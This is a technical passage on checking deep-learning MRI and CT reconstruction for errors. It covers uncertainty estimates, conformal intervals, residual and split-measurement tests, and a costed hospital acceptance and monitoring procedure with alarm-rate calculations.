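An accelerated scan is harder to check because the network's input contains aliasing as well as noise. Edupuganti, Mardani and colleagues (2019), in *Uncertainty Quantification in Deep MRI Reconstruction*, treated the aliasing as if it were Gaussian noise. They reweighted the k-space samples to make this more realistic and tested the idea on knee scans from a set of 19 patients. The estimate followed the true error closely, with an $R^2$ of 0.97 at twofold acceleration and 0.84 at sixteenfold. ($R^2$ is the share of the variation in one quantity that a straight-line relationship with the other explains.)

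However, Edupuganti and colleagues inferred $\sigma^2$ from the difference between the network's input and output, assuming the output was nearly correct. The first two terms of the estimate then cancel, leaving only the divergence term, so the estimate no longer protects against oversmoothing. A network that always returned a black image would have zero divergence and therefore zero estimated error. With the measured noise level, the one-weight example would give $1.01 - 0.01 + 0 = 1$, which is correct. For a safety check, the noise level needs to come from a separate measurement.

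In *SUREMap*, Kitichotkul, Metzler and colleagues (2020) also objected that this form of the estimate requires errors to be independent from pixel to pixel, and aliasing errors aren't. They used a reconstruction algorithm designed so that the remaining error at each step behaves like Gaussian noise with a known covariance. Their estimated error maps closely followed the true ones, but only after averaging over patches. They chose patches of 48 × 48 pixels as a compromise between accuracy and resolution. The method depends on that algorithm, so a hospital can't simply add it to a commercial product.

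Noise in CT images is correlated, and Kitichotkul and colleagues give a version of the formula for Gaussian noise with a known covariance. A physicist would have to supply that covariance, for example from the noise power spectrum, and account for how it varies across the patient. If the network works on raw photon counts, the noise follows a Poisson distribution and the estimate takes a different form (*Noise2Score*, 2021).

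A generalized version applies directly to $y = Ax + e$, but Metzler and colleagues explain that it covers only the part of the image that the measurements determine. For the scanner that measures only the sum of two pixels, this version could detect a wrong sum but could not tell (5, 5) from (9, 1).

### Disagreement between networks

Dropout and ensembles measure uncertainty by how much several reconstructions of the same scan differ. Like the four-run variance, they miss any error that all the reconstructions share. Ensemble members learn from the same training data, so they may well oversmooth an unfamiliar scan in the same way.

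In *How Should We Evaluate Uncertainty in Accelerated MRI Reconstruction?*, Trautmann, Wijeratne and colleagues (2025) found such shared errors in ensembles of five to ten networks. They reconstructed brain scans of presumed healthy people and measured the volumes of brain structures with automatic software. The two designs with the best image scores varied less between ensemble members than the weaker designs, but their volumes were further from those in the reference scans. A pixel-by-pixel map of the standard deviation did not show these errors. The scans were not unusually noisy, so shared errors can occur even on familiar data.

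### Intervals calibrated on earlier scans

Conformal prediction accounts for shared errors by comparing reconstructions with true images in advance. Giannakopoulos, Gautham Muthukumar and colleagues (2026), in *Pixelwise Uncertainty Quantification of Accelerated MRI Reconstruction*, trained a second network to predict a lower and an upper bound for every pixel. They tested these intervals on separate calibration scans with known true images and multiplied the interval widths by the smallest factor that gave the desired coverage. For brain scans at fourfold acceleration, the factor was 1.54, so the uncalibrated intervals were much too narrow.

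Wider intervals generally coincided with larger errors. At fourfold acceleration, the average within-scan correlation between interval width and error was 0.91 for brains and 0.80 for knees, after light smoothing of both maps. In several example images, the intervals were also wider at lesions, which would help a radiologist. Giannakopoulos and colleagues caution that the calibration set must be fairly large and resemble the new scans. Theirs had 689 brain volumes and only 50 knee volumes.

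The coverage guarantee assumes that the new scans and the calibration scans are exchangeable, meaning that shuffling them together would make no statistical difference. A scan with unfamiliar noise breaks this assumption. For example, if the image values are Gaussian, the one-weight denoiser trained at $\sigma = 0.1$ needs intervals of about ±0.16 to contain 90% of the true values at that noise level. At $\sigma = 0.5$, the same intervals would contain only about 26%. Intervals that adapt to the input might widen, but the guarantee would no longer apply.

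*Pitfalls of Conformal Predictions for Medical Image Classification* (2025) shows that changing the mix of diagnoses was enough to cause a loss of coverage in diagnosis. It recommends recalibrating for each new setting. For reconstruction, that would require new scans with reliable reference images, which are hard to obtain when the scans are noisy. *Conformal Prediction Under Covariate Shift* (2019) avoids new references by giving more weight to the calibration scans most like the new ones. This could help when noisy scans are rare in the calibration set, but not when it contains none.

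Even when the assumption holds, the guarantee is an average over patients. *Minimax Multi-Target Conformal Prediction with Applications to Imaging Inverse Problems* (2025), which applies the method to MRI, warns clinicians that the guarantee does not hold for each individual test sample. If noisy scans are rare, the intervals could be too narrow for most of them and still reach the promised coverage overall.

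### Clues from the intermediate steps

An unrolled network produces a series of intermediate images before the final one. *MRI Reconstruction Risk Estimation from Inference Dynamics* (Shor and Bronstein, 2026) used this series to predict the error without running the network again. It computed 16 features, such as how far the image moved in total, how direct its path was and whether successive corrections pointed the same way. A linear model then converted the features into a predicted error.

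They fitted the model on brain scans from 736 patients and tested it on 183 others from the same collection. They then applied it unchanged to 100 scans of 25 patients from M4Raw, a public collection of low-field MRI data. The table shows the correlation between predicted and actual error on a logarithmic scale. In the last column, the prediction is the average width of conformal intervals.

| Network | Steps, familiar scans | Steps, new scans | Interval width, new scans |
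|---|---|---|---|
| PromptMR+ | 0.906 | 0.856 | 0.422 |
| XPDNet | 0.804 | 0.630 | 0.298 |
| VarNet | 0.849 | −0.935 | 0.680 |

For VarNet, the prediction reversed, so the worst reconstructions received the lowest predicted errors. VarNet's median normalized squared error also rose from 0.0061 to 2.42, which is worse than the 1 that a black image would score. Shor and Bronstein don't know why the prediction reversed. Many properties of the scans changed at once, so the reversal can't be attributed to noise.

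The steps still contained useful information. After refitting only the slope and offset of the prediction with data from four of the new patients, Shor and Bronstein obtained an average correlation of +0.935 on the others. But the refit required fully sampled reference scans, and no one could have detected the reversal from the predictions alone.

For XPDNet, the first 12 of 25 steps predicted the error on new scans almost as well as all 25 (correlation of 0.622 versus 0.630). A warning could therefore come before the reconstruction finishes.

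Shor and Bronstein also tried a simpler signal, the mismatch between the final image and the measured k-space samples. Its correlation with VarNet's error was 0.974 on the new scans but only 0.214 on familiar ones. For PromptMR+, the correlation on the new scans was 0.149.

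## Testing the measured data against the reconstruction and the learned prior

Shor and Bronstein compared the error with the residual, $y - A\hat{x}$, which is the mismatch between the measurements $y$ and the forward model $A$ applied to the reconstruction $\hat{x}$. Computing it takes a moment and requires no reference image or second reconstruction. If the reconstruction were perfect, the residual would contain only the scanner's noise, so a hospital that has measured the noise can work out how large the residual should be.

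### The expected size of the residual

Suppose the scan has $m$ independent measured values, each with Gaussian noise of known standard deviation $\sigma$. The scaled sum of squares is

$$T = \frac{\|y - A\hat{x}\|^2}{\sigma^2}$$

For the true image, $T$ has a mean of $m$ and a standard deviation of $\sqrt{2m}$. A scan with 5,000 complex k-space samples has 10,000 values, counting real and imaginary parts separately, so $T$ should be near 10,000 with a standard deviation of about 141. If the noise is 10% stronger than assumed, the squared values are 1.21 times as large on average, which raises $T$ to about 12,100, almost 15 standard deviations too high.

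The test is only as reliable as the estimate of $\sigma$. The 0.2-second noise measurement in MRI has an error of about 1%, which shifts $T$ by about 200. This shift is more than one standard deviation of $T$, so an alarm set at $T = 10{,}300$ would go off too often.

Reconstruction also fits some of the noise, which lowers $T$. In a least-squares fit with $p$ adjustable components, the expected value of $T$ is $m - p$. With $m = 10{,}000$ and $p = 4{,}000$, this is 6,000, and noise 10% stronger than assumed raises it to 7,260. Someone who compared 7,260 with 10,000 instead of 6,000 would wrongly conclude that the noise was weaker than assumed.

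A neural network has no simple count of adjustable components. For the one-weight denoiser, which multiplies every value by $w$, the residual is $(1-w)y$. With 10,000 values and a true image variance of 1, the expected values of $T$ are:

| Training noise | Tested at $\sigma = 0.1$ | Tested at $\sigma = 0.5$ |
|---|---|---|
| $\sigma = 0.1$ ($w \approx 0.99$) | 99 | 5 |
| $\sigma = 0.5$ ($w = 0.8$) | 40,400 | 2,000 |

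None of these values is near 10,000, even when the training noise matches the test noise. But the mismatched denoiser stands out within each column. At $\sigma = 0.1$, the mismatched denoiser has a value of 40,400 instead of 99, which is a sign of the oversmoothing that the local Lipschitz value did not detect. At $\sigma = 0.5$, the mismatched denoiser has a value of 5 instead of 2,000, which is a sign of noise left in the image. The developer therefore has to find the normal range of $T$ for each network at each noise level.

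Stronger noise, lost anatomy, patient movement and an error in the forward model can all raise $T$, so a high value doesn't identify the cause. Turning the residual into an image can help, because lost anatomy may leave the outlines of organs, while noise has no recognizable structure.

### Errors that leave no residual

The residual does not show errors in the null space, such as the Mickey Mouse figure that Gottschling and colleagues' network added to a brain image.

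The residual is also useless when a method copies the measurements into its result. The simple diffusion correction step described by Çukur and colleagues does this, so $A\hat{x} = y$ and $T = 0$ no matter how noisy the scan is.

Copying the measured values also makes repeated reconstructions look too certain, because they all contain the same noise. Tricard, Brandstätter and colleagues (2026) measured this effect in simulated brain MRI with 64 of 256 k-space lines in *Do Not Let the Prior Heal the Anomaly*. They made 16 reconstructions of each scan and used the spread to calculate 90% intervals for the image components the scan had measured well. With DDNM, a diffusion method that imposes the measured values at every step, the intervals contained the true value 32.0% of the time. The average over eight methods was 68.3%.

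The proposed remedy, selective anchoring, keeps the well-measured components at their measured values and accounts for the noise in those values separately. One version adds different artificial noise to the measurements for each reconstruction. Another adds the known noise variance to any later statistical test. Anchoring raised the average coverage to 90.0%.

Some combinations of measurements can reveal the noise without any reconstruction. In parallel-beam CT, for example, the readings in every view should add up to the same total attenuation, so if the forward model is right, only noise can make the totals differ. Tricard and colleagues estimated the noise in simulated 64-view CT from the part of the data that no image could produce. Their estimate was 1.048 times the true level. Even this small error would lower the expected $T$ from 10,000 to about 9,100.

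### Splitting one measurement into two

A check that uses the same data as the reconstruction tends to be too favourable. Cross-validation avoids this by holding back some data and testing whether the reconstruction predicts them. However, holding back k-space lines would leave fewer for the reconstruction, and a patient rarely has a second, identical scan to test against.

Sprunck, Pereyra and Liaudat (2026), in *Bayesian Model Selection and Misspecification Testing in Imaging Inverse Problems*, instead split every measured value in two by adding artificial noise $w$:

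$$y^{+} = y + c\,w, \qquad y^{-} = y - \frac{w}{c}, \qquad c = \sqrt{\frac{\alpha}{1-\alpha}}$$

The artificial noise has the same standard deviation $\sigma$ as the scanner's noise, and $\alpha$ is a number between 0 and 1 that controls the split. The scanner's noise is the same in both parts, so it adds $\sigma^2$ to their covariance. The artificial noise has opposite signs in the two parts, so it adds $c \times (-1/c) \times \sigma^2 = -\sigma^2$. These terms cancel, so the errors in $y^{+}$ and $y^{-}$ are independent if the noise is Gaussian. With $\alpha = 0.25$, the noise is $2\sigma$ in $y^{-}$ and about $1.15\sigma$ in $y^{+}$.

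A diffusion prior then reconstructs several images from $y^{-}$, and the software calculates two scores. The prediction score is the average squared difference between $y^{+}$ and the measurements that these images would produce. Like the residual, it can't detect errors in the null space. For the image-difference score, the prior also reconstructs images from $y^{+}$, and a network that rates visual similarity compares the two sets. If the prior doesn't suit the scan, the two sets tend to contain different false details.

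Sprunck and colleagues tested both scores on simulated single-coil MRI with a prior trained on brain images. They set each score's alarm threshold at its 95th percentile on 50 reference brain scans, then tested 50 other brain scans and 50 knee scans.

| Score | Acceleration | Brain scans wrongly flagged | Knee scans flagged |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prediction | 4 | 6% | 94% |
| Prediction | 8 | 4% | 96% |
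| Image difference | 4 | 4% | 100% |
| Image difference | 8 | 0% | 100% |

Both scores worked well, but this test was easy because the prior had learned the folds on the surface of the brain and often added them to the knee images. A subtler shift was harder to detect. With a prior trained on photographs of faces, the image-difference score flagged 87% of faces from artworks when the images were slightly blurred, but only 60% when they were heavily blurred. This second test used only 15 artwork images.

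Invented detail can also look consistent. Sprunck and colleagues used the image-difference score to choose between a knee prior and a brain prior. The choice was correct for 88% of the knees at fourfold acceleration and 82% at eightfold. In one of the failures, the images reconstructed with the brain prior showed brain features in the knee but still scored better than those from the knee prior.

### When the noise differs from the assumed level

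The MRI noise was the same in every scan, so this experiment doesn't show how the scores respond to a noisier scan. The formulas suggest that the prediction score would be less independent if the real noise were $2\sigma$ but the software used $\sigma$. The scanner's noise would add $4\sigma^2$ to the covariance between the two parts, and the artificial noise would cancel only $\sigma^2$. At $\alpha = 0.25$, the errors in the two parts would have a correlation of about 0.54, so the score would partly check the reconstruction against some of the same noise that went into it.

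The image-difference score may not depend on the scanner's noise. Subtracting $y^{-}$ from $y^{+}$ leaves only artificial noise, whatever the scanner's noise was. A method that applied the same linear formula to $y^{+}$ and $y^{-}$ would therefore produce the same difference for a clean scan and a noisy one. Diffusion reconstruction isn't linear, so its score might still change, but that needs testing.

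Photon counts are easier to split because the method doesn't require knowing $\sigma$. The software assigns each photon at random to one of two parts, which are independent if the counts follow a Poisson distribution. Sprunck and colleagues tried this on blurred photographs and got results similar to those for Gaussian noise. The method might suit CT if the hospital had the raw counts, although the detector's electronic noise would make the split less exact.

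The test is slow. For one blurred photograph, 210 diffusion reconstructions took 1,802 seconds on a single older graphics processor, or about 8.6 seconds each. The MRI test used four splits with ten reconstructions each, which would take about six minutes per slice at the same speed. Sprunck and colleagues expect newer diffusion methods, which need as few as four to ten steps, to be much faster.

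### Distribution shift across a group of scans

The brain and knee priors in that experiment came from *Unsupervised Detection of Distribution Shift in Inverse Problems using Diffusion Models* (Shoushtari, Chandler and colleagues, 2025). The method in that paper estimates how much a whole group of scans differs from a prior's training data. It uses the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, a measure of the difference between two probability distributions that is zero when they are identical.

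Suppose $g_p$ is the denoiser in a diffusion model trained on one kind of image, such as brains, and $g_q$ is the denoiser in a model trained on another, such as prostates. The KL divergence between the two kinds of image is

$$D_{\mathrm{KL}}(p\,\|\,q) = \int_0^\infty \frac{\mathbb{E}\,\|g_p(x_\sigma) - g_q(x_\sigma)\|^2}{\sigma^3}\,d\sigma$$

Here $x_\sigma$ is a brain image with artificial noise of standard deviation $\sigma$, and $\mathbb{E}$ is the average over many such images. Both networks denoise the same brain image, and the formula adds up the difference between their outputs over all noise levels. The more the two kinds of image differ, the more the outputs differ.

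This formula requires clean images. Shoushtari and colleagues replace them with images made only from the measured frequencies and give more weight to frequencies that few scans include. For example, a frequency present in a quarter of the scans gets eight times the weight of one present in all of them. The sampling pattern has to vary between scans so that the scans together cover every frequency.

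The test used 20 brain slices, a brain model and a prostate model. With clean images, the divergence was 2.507. Estimates from measurements at sixfold and eightfold acceleration stayed between 2.518 and 2.530 as the standard deviation of the measurement noise rose from 0 to 0.2. In a similar test on photographs, raising the noise standard deviation from 0 to 1.0 changed the estimate only from 2.098 to 2.114.

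Shoushtari and colleagues present this stability as a strength, which it is when measuring a change in anatomy. But it is a serious weakness when detecting a change in noise, because the estimate hardly changes when the scans become noisier.

The stability also has less theoretical support than they claim. Their proof for noisy measurements assumes a known noise level and treats the average noise as zero even given the measured value. But if signal and noise both have a mean of zero and a variance of 1, a measured value of 2 contains noise of 1 on average. The results above are therefore better evidence of stability than the proof.

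A hospital could not use this method to check an individual patient because it requires a group of scans and a second diffusion model trained on images like the new ones. It may be more useful to a developer adapting a model. After Shoushtari and colleagues adapted the prostate model with 64 undersampled brain scans, the divergence fell and the peak signal-to-noise ratio of its brain reconstructions rose from 24.15 to 25.17 dB. The brain model reached 27.92 dB.

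### Finding the unfamiliar part of an image

*KLIP* (Kheirandish, Hong and Fridovich-Keil, 2026) checks a single scan using only one diffusion model as the prior. It uses the KL divergence to compare the images the model generates on its own with those it generates to fit the scan's measurements. If the two differ greatly, the scan is probably unlike the training data.

Diffusion reconstruction already calculates a correction towards the measurements at every step, so the method only has to add up the squared size of these corrections over a chosen range of steps, separately for each small block of the image. It uses blocks because a small abnormality has little effect on the total for the whole image. When Kheirandish and colleagues added a small star to CT images, the whole-image score did not separate the altered images from normal ones, but the block scores separated them much better.

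For their main CT test, Kheirandish and colleagues trained the prior on abdominal scans of potential organ donors with healthy livers. They then added realistic artificial tumours to 100 test images and simulated scans with only 24 viewing angles. Each score is an average over five reconstructions, so the check takes at least five times as long as making a single image. The method needs no examples of tumours, although the researchers tuned its settings for some of the tests.

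Tricard and colleagues adapted KLIP to brain MRI with real tumours and simulated measurements. The area under the receiver operating characteristic curve was 83.7%. With a threshold that wrongly flagged 5% of healthy slices, KLIP located 55.1% of the tumours. Selective anchoring raised the area under the curve to 93.7% and the share of tumours located to 71.2%.

Tumours, stars and unusual faces are all changes in what the image shows. A simple example from Kheirandish and colleagues, with one pixel and Gaussian distributions, makes it possible to work out what a change of noise would do. If the true pixel values have a variance of 1, the average divergence for familiar images is:

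| Actual noise | Assumed noise | Average divergence |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.80 |
| 1 | 1 | 0.35 |
| 1 | 0.5 | 1.04 |

When the software accounts for a scan's higher noise level, the score falls because noisier measurements move the result less far from the prior. A threshold set on clean scans could miss a tumour in a noisy one. When the software underestimates the noise, the score rises, and ordinary anatomy could trigger an alarm. KLIP would therefore need the correct noise level for each scan and separate thresholds for different noise levels.

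### Lesions that the prior weakens

A strong prior can also make a lesion fainter even when the measurements show it, and this gets worse as the noise increases. For a single Gaussian component, Tricard and colleagues calculate that the prior shrinks any departure from normal anatomy just as the one-weight denoiser shrinks its signal. When the noise is a third as strong as the normal variation, 90% of the departure remains, and doubling that noise reduces this to 69%.

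One of the few direct tests of how noise affects lesions in diffusion reconstruction used simulated brain scans. At the usual noise level, the methods without anchoring kept 89% to 93% of the tumour contrast. At eight times that level, the four methods tested kept only 72% to 84%, and anchoring restored 1.8 to 10.0 percentage points.

Tricard and colleagues also ran their lesion test with the CT noise underestimated by 20%, and it raised false alarms on 13.1% to 18.2% of healthy images, against a target of 5%. They simulated all the measurements, so the forward model was more accurate than it would be in a hospital. In photoacoustic imaging, which forms images from sound waves that light produces in tissue, forward-model errors about ten times as large as the noise worsened every anchored reconstruction of the lesions.

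Their results suggest that such checks need not be too slow to use. A version of their method with a specially trained network made 16 reconstructions of a small CT slice (128 × 128 pixels) in 5.9 milliseconds on a modern graphics processor. The complete lesion test takes longer because it also needs an estimate of the patient's healthy anatomy. In the MRI experiments, the software made this estimate by erasing alternating squares of the image and having a network fill them in 16 times. The result could still contain part of a lesion or alter healthy tissue. Sensitivity also remained low for small tumours. At an average of one false mark per four slices, the test found 10.1% of tumours between 11 and 23 mm across with anchoring and 6.9% without.

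## A checking procedure for a hospital

Suppose a hospital buys deep learning reconstruction for a CT scanner used for 40 patients a day and a 3-tesla MRI scanner used for 20. The CT software is closed, so the hospital can choose the dose, kernel and slice thickness but can't alter the data that enter the network. The MRI vendor lets the hospital's physicist export raw data and rerun the reconstruction on a separate computer. The times below are rough planning estimates.

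| Step | Who does it | What it needs | Time | What it can't catch | Status |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Questions to the vendor | Physicist and radiologist | Clearance summary, manual, written answers | 2 days | Faults the vendor hasn't found | Proposal |
| Standard acceptance tests | Physicist | Test phantoms | 1 day per scanner | Errors at noise levels outside the test | Established |
| Phantom scans at many noise levels | Physicist | Phantom with faint inserts | 1 day per scanner | Loss of real lesions | Proposal, using established measures |
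| Patient scans with added noise | Physicist and two radiologists | Stored raw data, known lesions | 1 to 2 weeks | Lesion types missing from the set | Proposal |
| Noise limits for every scan | Software, then technologist | Noise measurement that bypasses the network | Seconds, plus 5 minutes per alarm | Movement, erased lesions | Proposal |
| Residual or repeat test | Software, then physicist | Raw data; access to the network for the repeat test | Seconds to minutes | Null-space errors (residual), oversmoothing (repeat) | Proposal |
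| Conventional image for comparison | Technologist and radiologist | Vendor option, extra storage | A minute or two when opened | Lesions missing from both images | Vendor option; routine use is a proposal |
| Tests after an update | Physicist | Saved raw data and earlier results | 1 to 2 days | Changes that don't affect the saved cases | Established after major upgrades, otherwise a proposal |

### What the rules cover

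Under the American College of Radiology (ACR) standard for MRI equipment, whose current version took effect in July 2024, a medical physicist must test every scanner at installation, after major upgrades and at least once a year. The tests cover the SNR of each coil, artefacts and low-contrast detail, but none is specific to learned reconstruction. For CT, ACR's *Quality Control CT* makes acceptance testing and a documented quality control programme conditions of accreditation. In an older report on MRI acceptance testing, however, the AAPM described sites that accepted a scanner based on its first patient examination, with only the vendor's staff involved.

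ACR's *First practice parameter for imaging AI* (2026) announced the college's approval of recommendations for hospitals that use AI in imaging, including testing each model on local data, recording its version and monitoring its performance. The ACR excluded AI that operates only on the scanner, such as MRI acceleration and CT reconstruction, but the hospital can still use the same methods to check its reconstruction software.

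FDA clearance for a general indication isn't evidence that radiologists can find 4 mm liver metastases in the hospital's low-dose scans either. Delfino and colleagues explain that most imaging devices reach the US market through the 510(k) process, in which the FDA decides whether a new device is substantially equivalent to one already on the market. Many devices have very general indications, such as producing diagnostic images of the whole body. Manufacturers support these with laboratory tests and overall judgments of image quality, and generally don't supply results for specific diagnostic tasks. Manufacturers that choose to seek a more specific indication must provide data for that task. Delfino and colleagues work at the FDA, but their February 2026 paper does not represent the agency's policy.

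The EU's Medical Device Regulation requires clinical evidence suited to a device's intended purpose, and the AI Act sets accuracy and robustness requirements for high-risk systems (Mai, Pham and colleagues, 2026, *Evaluating the Safety of Deep Learning-Based Brain MRI Reconstruction*). The National Law Review reported in July 2026 that the EU had postponed the AI Act's high-risk obligations to December 2027 and August 2028.

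### Before purchase

The physicist starts with the product's 510(k) summary, which is in a public FDA database, and then sends the vendor written questions:

- What range of SNR (for MRI) or dose (for CT) did the training data cover, and how common were examples near each end?
- Which kernels, slice thicknesses and fields of view did the CT data include? Which field strengths, coils and acceleration factors did the MRI data include?
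- If the developers added artificial noise, how strong was it and what texture did it have?
- What does the software do with a scan outside this range?
- Can the hospital save the raw data, rerun the network and keep a conventional image?
- How will the vendor announce a change to the network?

Public descriptions may not answer the most important of these questions. *3D gadolinium-enhanced high-resolution near-isotropic pancreatic imaging* (Guan, Poujol and colleagues, 2025) describes the training of AIR Recon DL, a GE HealthCare MRI product. One of the researchers works for GE. The developers started with more than 10,000 pairs of near-perfect and typical images, then added noise and made other changes to produce 4.4 million training images. The article gives no noise levels, so a hospital couldn't use it to set limits.

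The same product also lets the user choose how much of the noise estimated by the network to remove, from 0% to 100%. Guan and colleagues chose 75%. If the network mistook a faint lesion for noise, removing 75% would leave about a quarter of the lesion's contrast, and removing 100% would leave none, so the hospital should ask which setting the vendor used in its tests.

Siemens Healthineers has published user guidance for its MRI product Deep Resolve Boost, *Helpful Hints for Using Deep Learning Image Reconstruction* by Zeller. The guidance calls SNR a primary indicator of good performance and warns that too little SNR can cause a loss of image features, but it gives no minimum value. Based on its list of common changes, halving the slice thickness, cutting the averages from 4 to 1 and raising the acceleration factor from 1 to 4 would together reduce the SNR to an eighth of its original value,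 before any loss from the g-factor.

The hospital also needs to know whether a product is designed for images that another network has already processed. In April 2026, Hall reported in *AI-Powered MRI Software Gets Expanded FDA Clearance for Use with Deep Learning* that the FDA had cleared SwiftMR, an MRI enhancement program, for use with scanner manufacturers' own deep learning reconstruction. The first network changes the strength and texture of the noise, so the hospital cannot tell from the scanner's raw noise whether the second network's input resembles its training data.

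The FDA has drafted a format for some of these answers, a short standard description of an AI model called a model card. An appendix to *Artificial Intelligence-Enabled Device Software Functions* (2025) includes one in an example 510(k) summary. The document was still a non-binding draft in July 2026, but the hospital can make a completed model card, with the training noise range added, a condition of purchase.

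### What published studies can support

The vendor will probably also send journal articles. Mai and colleagues reviewed 263 studies of brain MRI reconstruction and related methods, published from 1995 to 2026, to see how researchers had tested them. Only 57 studies used human readers, and only 18 (6.8%) reported both an image score and a reader assessment on the same data. In 76 studies (28.9%), the researchers raised a concern about robustness or distribution shift, but almost always as a caveat rather than as something they planned to test.

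Most of these counts are lower bounds, because the reviewers assigned the categories from titles, abstracts and index terms. They found no study that used a model observer, but they may have missed some because their search terms did not include model observers.

Their calculation of how little a local error changes an average score doesn't depend on these counts. Suppose a network erases a stroke of 100 mm³, about 5.8 mm across, and the mean squared error there becomes 100 times the error in the rest of the brain. Whole-brain PSNR falls by only about 0.03 dB. A vendor's table of PSNR values therefore can't support a claim about small strokes, however many patients it covers. The hospital should ask for a reader study of the relevant lesions at its own noise levels. If there is none, it has to get the evidence from its own acceptance tests.

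### At acceptance

After the standard tests, the physicist scans a CT phantom at six doses, from half the lowest dose in the hospital's protocols to twice the highest. The physicist makes ten short scans at each dose, 60 in all, to provide data for the noise power spectrum. The software then reconstructs the same raw data with three kernels and two slice thicknesses, which gives 36 combinations of dose, kernel and thickness without further scanning. The physicist compares each deep learning image with filtered back projection, using the measures of noise, grain and resolution from the study by Meier and colleagues.

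AAPM's *Performance Evaluation of Computed Tomography Systems* (2019) calls for measures that relate to a clinical task. The phantom should therefore contain small, faint inserts, because a test on a large rod can miss a loss of contrast in small lesions.

For MRI, the physicist can vary the noise by changing the number of averages. Zeller shows images made with 16 averages down to 1, a reduction that lowers the SNR to a quarter. With one average, the conventional image contains mainly noise, while the Deep Resolve image keeps coarse structures but smooths away fine ones.

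Phantom results alone have misled radiologists before. When iterative CT reconstruction became commercially available in 2009, researchers reported noise reductions of around 75% in water phantoms. But Szczykutowicz, Nett and colleagues (2021) recall in *Protocol Optimization Considerations for Implementing Deep Learning CT Reconstruction* that radiologists detected fewer lesions after large dose reductions in routine abdominal imaging.

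The next test therefore uses real MRI scans with artificial noise added. The physicist selects stored scans with 40 small lesions, confirmed by other imaging or follow-up, and some scans without lesions. To double the noise in a scan, the physicist must add noise with a standard deviation of $\sqrt{3}\,\sigma$, or about $1.73\sigma$, because the variances add. The added noise should also have the same correlations between coils as the scanner's own noise.

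With three noise levels and two reconstructions, the 40 lesion scans produce 240 sets of images. At two minutes per set, each radiologist needs eight hours to read them, plus time for the scans without lesions. The radiologists should read the versions of each scan weeks apart, so that they don't remember where the lesion was. The check therefore takes much longer in calendar time than the working time in the table.

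Radiologists should mark lesions as well as rate the images, because ratings and rankings measure preference, and in one liver study the radiologists preferred the images in which they found fewer lesions. Ranking is a better way to collect opinions than scoring on a scale. Mai and colleagues describe a study in which radiologists agreed with each other 70.4% of the time when ranking images and 25% of the time when scoring them.

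If a lesion disappears from both the conventional and the learned image, the scan probably contains too little information and the protocol needs to change. If it disappears only from the learned image, the network is more likely to be the cause. Even if the radiologists find all 40 lesions, the true miss rate for similar lesions could be as high as 7%, at 95% confidence.

Because the CT software doesn't accept added noise, the physicist can ask the vendor to simulate low-dose scans, or can reconstruct stored scans with 1 mm slices instead of 3 mm. The thinner slices increase the noise about 1.7 times without exposing anyone to more radiation, but they are an imperfect substitute for a low dose because they also give small lesions more contrast.

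The lower SNR limit for each MRI protocol is then the lowest SNR at which the radiologists reliably found the lesions, or the bottom of the vendor's training range if that is known and higher.

### During routine scanning

Software compares the noise in every scan with these limits before the patient leaves. For MRI it uses the noise-only measurement and the g-factor, and for CT it measures the noise in the filtered back projection image. When a scan is outside the limits, the technologist checks for a simple cause, such as a badly placed coil or the wrong protocol, and asks the radiologist whether to repeat the scan. A repeat CT scan exposes the patient to more radiation, so the radiologist may read the conventional image instead.

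The residual and repeat tests are possible only on the MRI scanner, and even there the data may be missing. Mai and colleagues report that commercial scanners don't normally export the raw data and coil sensitivities that such checks need. Guan and colleagues had to exclude 14 of 79 otherwise suitable patients because their raw data were unavailable. The hospital should therefore save raw data automatically for at least a few days and run these tests on scans that the noise check flags.

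Keeping a conventional image is simpler. Deep Resolve Boost has a preview option that runs a conventional reconstruction before the learned one, and Zeller recommends it for setting up new protocols. He writes that the settings are probably too ambitious if the user wouldn't feel confident making a clinical decision from the preview. He also shows spine scans in which high acceleration produces clouds of noise in the conventional image. The same areas look clean in the learned image but may have lost detail.

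Delfino and colleagues show why this comparison helps. They added a simulated lesion to a brain scan and reconstructed the scan with a conventional method and a neural network. At fourfold acceleration, the lesion was visible in both images. At eightfold, it disappeared from both, but only the conventional image looked obviously poor. The network's eightfold image even had a lower root mean squared error than the conventional fourfold image, although only the latter showed the lesion. A radiologist couldn't have found the lesion in the conventional eightfold image, but would have seen that the scan was inadequate.

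A comparison image can also help identify false findings. Delfino and colleagues cite the case of a 30-year-old man whose hip MRI, reconstructed with deep learning, appeared to show cartilage damage that did not exist.

If the hospital follows Zeller's advice strictly, it can only use accelerations at which the conventional image is still good enough for diagnosis, and it would give up much of the time that learned reconstruction can save. If it accepts higher accelerations, all the previews will look poor and radiologists will stop learning anything from them. A reasonable compromise is to keep the preview for every patient but open it only after an alarm or when a finding is in doubt. For protocols with routinely poor previews, the hospital would have to rely on its own lesion tests.

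### How many alarms to expect

Together the two scanners examine 60 patients a day. If the noise check wrongly flags 5% of normal scans, it causes about three needless reviews a day. Suppose that one scan in 500 is truly out of range and that the check catches 95% of these. The hospital then has 0.12 such scans a day, or about 30 in 250 working days, and catches 0.114 a day. The share of alarms that are real is

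$$\frac{0.114}{0.114 + 2.994} \approx 3.7\%$$

About 26 of every 27 alarms would be false. Checking them at five minutes each would take only 15 minutes a day, but staff might soon start dismissing alarms without checking them.

The table compares this rule with three alternatives, assuming that the tests make independent errors.

| Rule | Needless reviews per day | Out-of-range scans caught per year | Alarms that are real |
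|---|---|---|---|
| One test, 5% false alarms, 95% caught | 3.0 | 28.5 of 30 | 3.7% |
| Stricter limit, 1% false alarms, 80% caught | 0.6 | 24 of 30 | 14% |
| Alarm if any of three such 5% tests is positive | 8.5 | Almost all 30 | 1.4% |
| Second test on flagged scans only, 5% false alarms, 80% caught | 0.15 | 22.8 of 30 | 38% |

Running every test and responding to any positive result would therefore give the staff more alarms than they could handle. Using a second test only on flagged scans removes most false alarms, but it misses about seven out-of-range scans a year instead of one or two. Assuming that the tests are independent is also optimistic, because an error in the measured noise level could affect both the noise check and the residual test. For this hospital, the best choice may be to show the conventional image automatically after any noise alarm, which adds little work, and to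 call the physicist only if the second test is also positive.

All these figures depend on how common out-of-range scans are. If one scan in 50 were out of range, perhaps because the hospital treated many very large patients, 28% of the alarms from the single test would be real.

The false-alarm rate is uncertain too. If the hospital sets its limit at the 95th percentile of 100 normal scans, the true rate could be from about 2% to 10%, or one to six needless reviews a day. The hospital should check the rate again after a few months. Out-of-range scans are rare, so the physicist has to estimate the share caught from the scans with added noise.

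The daily number of alarms can be useful even when individual alarms are false. With an average of about three a day, eight or more would occur by chance only about once in 70 working days, so a day with eight alarms is a good reason to look for a failing coil or a changed protocol.

### After a software update

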